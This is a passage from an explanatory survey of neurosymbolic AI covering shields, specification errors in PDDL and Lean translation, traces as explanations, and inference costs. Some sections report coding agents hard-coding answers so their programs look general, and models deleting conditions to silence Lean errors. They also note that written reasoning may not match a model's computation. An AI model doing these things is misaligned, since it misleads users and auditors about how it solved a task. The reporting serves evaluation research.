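The rule excludes "pedestrian, go", which was the most probable combination. The most probable one is now "no pedestrian, go", so the car still drives on. The rule has lowered the probability of a pedestrian from 0.60 to 0.31, because "no pedestrian" satisfies it just as well as "stop" does. A designer can prevent this by having the system decide whether there is a pedestrian before it applies the rule, and then apply the rule only to the action. The system would choose "pedestrian", which leaves "stop" as the only option. The car would still drive on if the network had missed the pedestrian.

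A shield checks each action before the system carries it out. It can also operate during training, to keep a robot that learns by trial and error from trying something dangerous. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment. For example, a shield might keep a car far enough from any obstacle to brake in time. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 50 kilometers per hour, that is about 14 meters if the car decelerates at 7 meters per second squared, but about 96 meters on ice that allows only 1. A shield that assumes a dry road can therefore let a car on ice get too close to an obstacle to stop.

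Designers can also check finished outputs. Chiatti and colleagues give the example of networks that predict new facts for a database, where a later check can remove any that break the database's rules. If the rules require birthplaces to be cities, the check would catch the claim that Mozart was born in 1756 Street, but not the false claim that he was born in Vienna. Szeider's system checks earlier, while a language model is building a problem description one constraint at a time. A validator rejects any invalid constraint and reports the line and column of the error, so the description is always well formed, though it may still describe the wrong problem.

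Proving that a whole system meets its specification is often too hard. In those cases, Marra and colleagues suggest weaker forms of certification, such as a limit on the probability of failure or a guarantee that holds only under stated operating conditions. Engineers can also certify individual components, but researchers still have to work out when guarantees about the components extend to the whole system.

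### Valid translations of the wrong problem

None of these checks tests whether the specification itself is correct. A language model that writes the specification from a request in ordinary words can make a mistake before any of the checks apply.

An early example comes from Cyc, the project to encode common sense. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus describe asking GPT-3 to write, in Cyc's formal language, the question of whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on September 25, 2022. GPT-3 produced a formula with a blue object, Paris and the right date, which at first amazed the Cyc team. But the formula ended with `(touched ?object ?date)`, which described the object and the date as touching. Nothing in the formula stood for "you", and several of its predicates (the names for properties and relations) were wrong.

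Colelough called the result "absolutely garbage" and concluded that simply joining a network to a symbolic engine is pointless. Lenat and Marcus were more hopeful. They thought repairing a garbled formula might be easier for Cyc than translating the English sentence from scratch. Cyc could also translate its own formulas into English, which would provide sentences with known translations for correcting the language model.

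Translation errors can be much smaller than this. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes a model that translates premises into logic for a solver. If one premise uses the predicate "like" and another uses "likes", the solver treats them as unrelated and misses the conclusion. A model can also leave out "for all" or add a premise that isn't in the text. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that don't run from those that run but encode the wrong problem. As with Logic-LM, the solver reports only the first kind.

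In PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, a domain file defines the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A planner then looks for actions that reach the goal. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a planner reliably exposes missing objects or starting facts that make a problem invalid or unsolvable. But if someone wants a robot to bring two cups and the model writes a goal with only one, the planner will find a valid plan for one cup without detecting the mistake.

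In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had language models write problem files from descriptions. Their system accepted a file if it was valid, led to a working plan and passed a check by a critic, a language model that compared the file with the description. Otherwise it returned the file with feedback, allowing up to three attempts in all. The table gives the percentages for about 60 standard problems, such as stacking blocks, for which software could test whether a file had the same meaning as a reference version.

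| Model | Accepted at first | Accepted after repair | Right meaning at first | Right meaning after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3 | 50.0 | 18.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.6 | 100 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, the system accepted nearly twice as many files as it should have, judging by their meaning, and repair increased acceptance more than it increased correctness. On a second set of problems, repair reduced this model's exact matches with the reference files from 66.7 to 56.7 percent. The critic's errors may partly explain these results. The researchers reviewed 24 of its decisions and agreed with only 13, and it had rejected eight files that were faithful to their descriptions.

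The stronger models made few mistakes on these problems, but did less well when problems also involved time and quantities. On those harder problems, the system accepted 98.3 percent of GPT-5.5's files, but only 6.7 percent exactly matched the references. Two different files can describe a task equally well, so this comparison doesn't give the true error rate. On the other hand, most of the descriptions were already close to the formal version, and people's ordinary requests are vaguer. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested informal goals for video game testing and found that current models usually translate them correctly but still make subtle errors.

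### When repair fixes only the form

Translations of mathematical statements can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a textbook says that √(x²) = |x| for every real number *x*, and a model translates this into Lean as √(x²) = *x* for every *x* that is at least 0. Lean accepts this statement and will check a proof of it, but the statement leaves out negative numbers.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors with 227 statements from university textbooks. Its agent, built from GPT-5.2, could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the agent's translations as valid, but only 57.7 percent also passed a check of their meaning by two language models. Human reviewers examined all 67 valid translations that the models had rejected and confirmed errors in 54. So for nearly a quarter of the textbook statements,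 the agent produced valid Lean whose meaning differed from the original.

Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's improvement in producing valid statements, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that failed the test of meaning. A model can remove an error message by dropping the condition that caused it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) similarly reports that, for a logic textbook, letting models work as agents produced more valid translations but did not increase the number of correct ones.

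Newer models translate far better. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, accepted 83 percent of the statements that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated in a single attempt, compared with 21 percent of its own. A closer review of the 54 valid translations it had rejected found real translation errors in only 4, and most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. The true number of errors may be higher, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models and was partly checking its own work.

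Some passages of mathematical prose have no faithful translation into Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of a text that defines a number as the smallest *n* for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, no such number exists. A translator could get Lean to accept the definition by setting the number to 0 in that case, but this would change the meaning. No general method can determine whether such equations have solutions, so a faithful translator must sometimes refuse to translate. A Lean proof that an AI system translated from prose therefore doesn't guarantee that the prose proof is correct, although the Lean theorem still holds.

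Feedback helps more when a system can test the result against the original request. Szeider reports that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 101 problems in a constraint benchmark, while the best fixed sequence of prompts solved about 70 percent. The agent could run its constraints and examine the solution. In one puzzle, the numbers grew to 20 digits and overflowed, so the agent rewrote the problem to add column by column and carry digits. An agent can also check a finished timetable for a teacher with two classes at once, but the statement of a theorem produces no such result to inspect.

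People also make these mistakes. Before testing his agent, Szeider had to clarify 31 ambiguous problem descriptions and correct 19 of the benchmark's reference models. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found formal statements in a well-known mathematics benchmark that left out conditions or made the problem easier. Human specifications therefore need checking too, though people can review a fixed specification more thoroughly than one a model writes anew for every request.

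### What a trace explains

Once the neural network has produced the symbols, the record of the program's steps is an unusually reliable explanation of its output. The refund software's log might show a price of 78, a refund of 78 and the rule that allowed it. An auditor can change the price to 18, run the program again and confirm that it rejects the refund of 78.

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) wants AI systems to have several checkpoints, which are intermediate values that people can read and change before the system acts, and that the rest of the computation uses. In Yang's example of a refund, the checkpoint is the amount. Yang doesn't count a language model's written reasoning as a checkpoint, because it doesn't always reflect the computation that produced the answer, so changing it may not have the expected effect.

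The log doesn't show why the network read 78. Marra and colleagues point out that explanations from neurosymbolic systems in general are faithful to the symbolic computation but don't show how the network arrived at its symbols. If the network has learned a reasoning shortcut, the names in the log may also be misleading.

A readable chain of reasons can be useful even when it doesn't describe how a system reached its answer. Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which statistics produced many very noisy links between genetic mutations and diseases. Cyc looked for biological steps that could account for each link. One chain might run from a mutation to a protein, and through further reactions to early bone loss. It might also imply that the patient has slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could check in the records. The chain gives people a reason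 to believe the link and a way to test it, though it doesn't explain how the statistical method found the link.

AlphaProof can't explain why it chose a particular step, but people can add knowledge to it. Chiatti and colleagues point out that a user can give AlphaProof a new lemma (an intermediate result to build on) or AlphaGo new rules, because the systems represent lemmas and rules explicitly.

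### Programs that compute an answer and programs that draw one

A program written by a coding agent may not show how the agent reached its answer, because the agent can find the answer beforehand and hard-code it. Luo and colleagues tested for this in 1,385 programs that had solved visual puzzles by drawing the answer as a video. They ran each program again on a different puzzle of the same kind. A general program computes a new answer from the new image, while a hard-coded program draws the same answer again, which is now wrong.

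One puzzle's task was to draw a red ring around the second-largest circle. Codex wrote a general program that found the colored regions, sorted them by area and took the second. On a new image with four circles instead of three, the program again ringed the right one. In another puzzle, a figure had to take the shortest valid route through a grid of numbered cells. Codex worked out the route by looking at the picture and wrote the route's nine corner cells into the program as fixed values. The resulting video looks just like one from a program that searches for the route.

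The share of general programs was 67 percent for perception puzzles, 45 percent for puzzles about transforming objects, 33 percent for abstract rules and 27 percent for stored knowledge. Hard-coded programs made up 6 percent for transformation, 26 percent for abstract rules and 28 percent for knowledge. The rest transferred only part of the answer or drew a different wrong one. These figures somewhat overstate how often the agents wrote general programs, because a program that crashed while measuring the new image also counted as general.

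Claude Code's programs were general 61 percent of the time and Codex's 35 percent, but Codex scored higher on the puzzles. The score therefore doesn't show whether a program contains the reasoning.

Hard-coding weakens the claim that code shows how a system reasons. The trace of a hard-coded program still faithfully shows how the program made the drawing, but the agent chose the answer earlier, either inside the network or in other code it ran while exploring the image. An auditor would therefore need the whole session, not just the final program. Zhao and colleagues call for records that show whether an agent's actions rest on what is in the image. They also warn that a program can draw a convincing chart from the wrong data. Running the program on a second input, as Luo and colleagues did, is a simple way to check whether it computes its answer.

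### The assurance each design can offer

A system that uses symbols alone can guarantee a true conclusion from true facts, as long as its rules have no exceptions. Cyc often can't guarantee this, because most of its rules hold only by default. It collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific ones, which can produce a reasonable guess with supporting reasons but not a proof. For example, if most residents of Vitoria speak Basque at home, Cyc would expect a Spaniard living there to do so too, even though most Spaniards speak Spanish.

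A trained hybrid can guarantee that its outputs follow the rules, given the symbols its network produces. Its developers must also measure how often those symbols are wrong before they can claim anything about the real world. If the network misreads one receipt in 200, the shop can expect its refund rule to work as intended on at least 99.5 percent of receipts, provided they resemble the test receipts. The guarantees for a hybrid with a shield are therefore much stronger for its actions than for its perception.

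An end-to-end network has no internal step where a rule could apply. Engineers can test it, and for some networks they can prove limited properties, for example that slight changes to an image won't change the answer. Chiatti and colleagues note that such proofs often depend on simplified assumptions or take a lot of computation. Developers can also put a grammar or shield around the network, but the guarantee then comes from the added symbolic layer.

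When a model writes code, the interpreter runs the program exactly as written, but each new program may misstate the task or contain a hard-coded answer. The assurance is strongest when people write or review a short specification that stays fixed, and the model writes only what a checker can test against it. Lean proofs work this way: a person reads the theorem statement, and Lean checks the proof. For the refund software, the shop could write the payment limits itself and let the model write the code that handles each request. The model's mistakes could then cause a wrong refund, but not one above those limits, as long as the limits use prices from the shop's sales records rather than the network's reading of a receipt.

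## What each design costs to build and run

A person can write the payment limits for the refund software in a few minutes. Other parts of these systems cost far more, and which part costs the most depends on the design.

| Design | People's work | Training | Each new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols alone | Writing the rules and entering the facts | None | Usually very cheap, but a hard search can take too long to finish |
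| Trained hybrid | Writing rules, often again for each task | Network training, with a calculation through the rules for every example | One pass through the network, then the symbolic layer |
| End-to-end network | Collecting labeled examples | Network training, which is very expensive for general models | One pass for a small network, or a long text from a language model |
| Code-writing model | Describing the task and checking the program | None for the user | A session with the model, or almost nothing if an existing program does the job |

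A symbolic program can cost very little to run. AlexNot, for example, costs $0.000035 per puzzle. In trained hybrids, the calculation through the rules can become so large that training never finishes.

### Why exact inference is expensive

During training, DeepProbLog computes the probability of the labeled sum for every example and recomputes it whenever the network's outputs change. Two one-digit numbers have 10 × 10, or 100, possible readings. Two N-digit numbers fill 2N images, so they have 10²ᴺ possible readings, which is 10,000 for N = 2 and 100 million for N = 4.

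Researchers call the general problem weighted model counting. Here, a "model" means an assignment of values to all the symbols that makes a formula true, not a trained network. Each model has a weight, in this case its probability, and the task is to add up the weights of all the models. DeepProbLog solved a tiny case of this problem when it added 0.56 and 0.06 to get the probability of a sum of 7.

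The number of terms grows quickly. Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NeSI*, point out that only 6 pairs of digits add up to 13, but 64 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 135. In their tests, DeepProbLog's running time rose about a hundredfold with each added digit.

Weighted model counting is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"), which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are individually easy to check, such as completing a half-filled Sudoku. Nobody has found such a method. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, because the count also answers that question. A satisfiability solver can stop once it finds one assignment that works, but a counter has to account for all of them. Still, *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) notes that a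 variety of counting programs work well in practice, because many real formulas have structure that shortens the calculation.

### Structure that shrinks the problem

Addition has this kind of structure. Suppose the images show 28 + 35 and the label is 63. The right-hand digits must add up to 3, or to 13 with a carry. The left-hand digits must then add up to 6 without a carry, or to 5 with one. If the network's outputs give these four sums probabilities of 0.02, 0.72, 0.05 and 0.90, the probability of the label is:

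0.02 × 0.05 + 0.72 × 0.90 = 0.649

The result in the left column depends on its own two digits and whether there was a carry, but not on which digits produced the carry. The first column therefore has 100 cases, and each further column has 200, 100 with a carry and 100 without. For two four-digit numbers, that makes 700 cases instead of 100 million.

In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, a system that adds two-digit numbers using carries computes the probabilities of 22 statements about single digits, instead of 199 about whole sums. *DeepProofLog* gives a general condition for this shortcut. Roughly, the problem must break into a chain of steps, each with a manageable number of possibilities.

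Multiplication fits this pattern less well. In the product of two three-digit numbers, the middle column depends on all six digits. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that a simple version based on carries ran out of graphics memory at three digits, so the researchers had to split the calculation further with extra variables. Sudoku is harder still, because every cell belongs to a row, a column and a box, and no order of cells separates the grid into nearly independent parts. In van Krieken and colleagues' tests, exact inference could determine whether a 4 × 4 grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku, but timed out on 9 × 9 grids.

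A programmer also has to notice the structure and write rules to suit it, so the carry method reduces computing time partly by taking more of the programmer's time.

### Faster exact calculation

DeepProbLog compiles its rules into a formula of additions and multiplications called an arithmetic circuit. The rules stay the same throughout training, so a system can compile them once and reuse the circuit with new probabilities. Each use takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The result is exact, but compilation is #P-hard and the circuit may be very large. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits of 776, 12,660 and 1,015,867 nodes for adding numbers of one, two and three digits.

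Graphics processors are fast when they can apply one operation to many numbers at once, as in the layers of a neural network. Circuits are much less regular, and existing systems usually processed them one node at a time. Processing a circuit that finds routes across a 12 × 12 map from the game *Warcraft* this way took 11.5 seconds per batch of 128 examples on an ordinary processor and 18.9 seconds on a graphics processor.

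KLay sorts the nodes into layers, so that each layer uses values only from the one before it. Where a value has to skip a layer, KLay adds a node that passes it on. The graphics processor can then compute a whole layer at once. This cut the time for the *Warcraft* circuit to 1.6 milliseconds, about 7,000 times faster than on the ordinary processor. The neural network took 2.8 milliseconds, so the symbolic part was no longer the slower one.

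For one-digit addition, one pass through the training data took 1.3 seconds with KLay, compared with 242 seconds with DeepProbLog. Some of the speedup comes from processing many examples together, which DeepProbLog can't do. KLay doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also doesn't prevent circuits from growing, so it helps only if the compiled circuit fits in memory.

### Approximate calculation

When exact calculation is too slow, a system can estimate the probability from a random sample of readings. The amount of computation then depends on the sample size, but the feedback is noisy. If an untrained network gives every digit the same probability, at most one random reading in 10,000 will produce a given sum of two four-digit numbers. On the *Warcraft* maps, a sampling method that van Krieken and colleagues tried found the best route only 44 percent of the time on average.

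Another approach searches through the readings and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability. In the earlier example with a sum of 7, the network read the first image as 3 or 5 and the second as 4 or 2. Once the search has confirmed that 3 and 4 fit, the probability is at least 0.56. Once it has ruled out 3 and 2, which have a probability of 0.24, the probability is at most 0.76. Checking the remaining readings gives the exact value, 0.62, but the system can stop earlier if the range is narrow enough or time runs out.

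*DPNL* (2026) tested this on sums of two four-digit numbers. The exact search took 6.1 seconds per example, while a version that could stop early took 0.27 seconds and came within one percentage point of the exact search's accuracy. DeepProbLog didn't finish even with three-digit numbers. The bounds guarantee a maximum error for each estimate, but they may still be far apart when time runs out if the problem is badly structured.

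A-NeSI, van Krieken and colleagues' own method, trains a second neural network to approximate the inference. It generates digit probabilities, draws digits from them, and adds the digits with the actual rule. The second network learns to predict the sum from the probabilities. This training data requires no images, so the system can generate an unlimited amount of it. The digit reader then trains on feedback that passes through the second network instead of the exact calculation.

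With this method, a digit reader learned from 2,000 sums of 15-digit numbers. When ordinary addition computed the final answers, 75.9 percent were right, about what 99 percent accuracy per digit would give. When the second network predicted the sums itself, only 54.7 percent were right, so it approximated addition well enough to train the reader but not to replace addition.

It was not always good enough for training either. On *Warcraft* maps, A-NeSI found the best route 95 percent of the time on 12 × 12 grids but only 17 percent on 30 × 30 grids. Van Krieken and colleagues suspect that errors in the second network pushed the training in the wrong direction. Adding the sampling method raised the average on the larger maps to 68 percent, but results varied widely. Six out of ten runs scored above 93 percent, and the others stayed near 25 percent.

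Marra and colleagues reject the general claim that neurosymbolic systems can't scale. They cite a protein design method that avoids the global calculation during training by considering each variable given the values of the others. The method handled samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. The measurements above partly support their view. Large problems are feasible when they have suitable structure or tolerate approximation, but a designer can't count on either in advance.

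### The price of readable rules

A system needs even more resources if it has to discover its rules as well as train its network. Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026) compared such a system with an end-to-end network in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*. Each input was a row of eight handwritten digits, where 1 meant "true" and 2 meant "false". A hidden set of rules determined whether the label was yes or no.

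The hybrid started with no rules and an untrained network. In each of up to 500 generations, it produced candidates with added or simplified rules, trained a network for each for five passes over the data, and kept one of the fittest. Across 150 runs with 30 hidden sets of rules, its median accuracy approached 99 percent.

The end-to-end network learned directly from the yes-or-no labels and reached a median above 98 percent after 100 passes, though a few runs failed to learn. Each generation of the hybrid had about a dozen or more candidates, so two generations required more passes than the end-to-end network's whole training. One hybrid run that got stuck for a while needed 74 generations.

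Thoma and colleagues accept that the end-to-end network does as well or better with much less computation. They call the difference the price of interpretability and argue that it can be worth paying in medicine, credit decisions or criminal justice, where experts may need to read, correct and approve the rules. This is reasonable if users need the rules themselves, but the extra computation doesn't help someone who needs only the labels. The result also provides little evidence about hybrids such as DeepProbLog, which start with rules that people have already written.

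### What coding agents use

A code-writing model moves most of the cost from training to use. Luo and colleagues had agents solve visual puzzles by writing programs that draw the answers, and recorded the resources each puzzle required. The table gives the average per puzzle for every measure except time, which is the median.

| Agent | Score | Tool calls | Seconds | Input tokens | Output tokens |
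|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.923 | 3.2 | 22 | 57,000 | 1,200 |
| Claude Code | 0.894 | 9.2 | 105 | 233,000 | 7,300 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.893 | 25.3 | 218 | 659,000 | 7,500 |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 0.572 | 48.0 | 378 | 1,569,000 | 16,300 |

The first three agents had similar scores, but Gemini CLI used roughly eight times as many calls as Codex, ten times as much time and twelve times as many input tokens. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a puzzle would cost about $0.13 with Codex and $1.39 with Gemini CLI. Actual costs would differ because prices vary between models and the agents count and reuse tokens differently.

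Input tokens dominate because an agent typically rereads the session each time it decides what to do next. Token use also depends on how the agent works. Codex usually looked at the picture, wrote its program and stopped. It checked its output on only 14 percent of puzzles, while Claude Code checked on 94 percent. Gemini CLI rarely opened the picture, and ran about 17 small scripts per puzzle to inspect the pixels instead. For both Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the puzzles with the most calls had the lowest scores, probably because the agents worked longest on the hardest ones.

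Using code can also take less time and money than long reasoning in words. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary models with an interpreter and two worked examples used 10 to 81 percent fewer output tokens than the matching reasoning models and took 16 to 47 percent less time. Finding the examples for all eight tasks cost less than $25 per model, while training DeepSeek R1 from V3 cost about $300,000.

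Most people don't have to choose between those two sums, because DeepSeek paid for the training once and anyone can now use R1 for any task, including competition mathematics, where reasoning models were clearly better. For a user choosing between released models, the relevant costs are the running costs, where the savings are much smaller.

### When to write a program once

The cheapest way to use a code-writing model is often to keep the program. After that, each new input needs only the executor. Writing a program pays off once the number of inputs exceeds:

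(cost of writing and checking the program) / (cost of a model call − cost of a program run)

Suppose a factory photographs metal parts on a plain background and wants the width of each. With made-up prices, asking a model about each photograph costs $0.02, while an agent can write a measuring program for $1.40 that costs $0.0001 per run. The program saves $0.0199 per photograph, so it breaks even after about 70 photographs.

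If an engineer also spends an hour testing the program, at a cost of $60, the total rises to $61.40 and the break-even point to about 3,100 photographs. The engineer's time costs far more than the agent's tokens. Sending the 5 percent of photographs that the program can't handle to the model would raise the break-even point only slightly, to about 3,250.

The program saves money only if it remains useful for that long. If the factory takes 1,000 photographs a month and changes its parts every month, writing a new program would cost $61.40 a month, while using the model would cost $20. The factory would also have to ask for a program that works on new photographs, because a coding agent may hard-code the answer for the photograph it is given.
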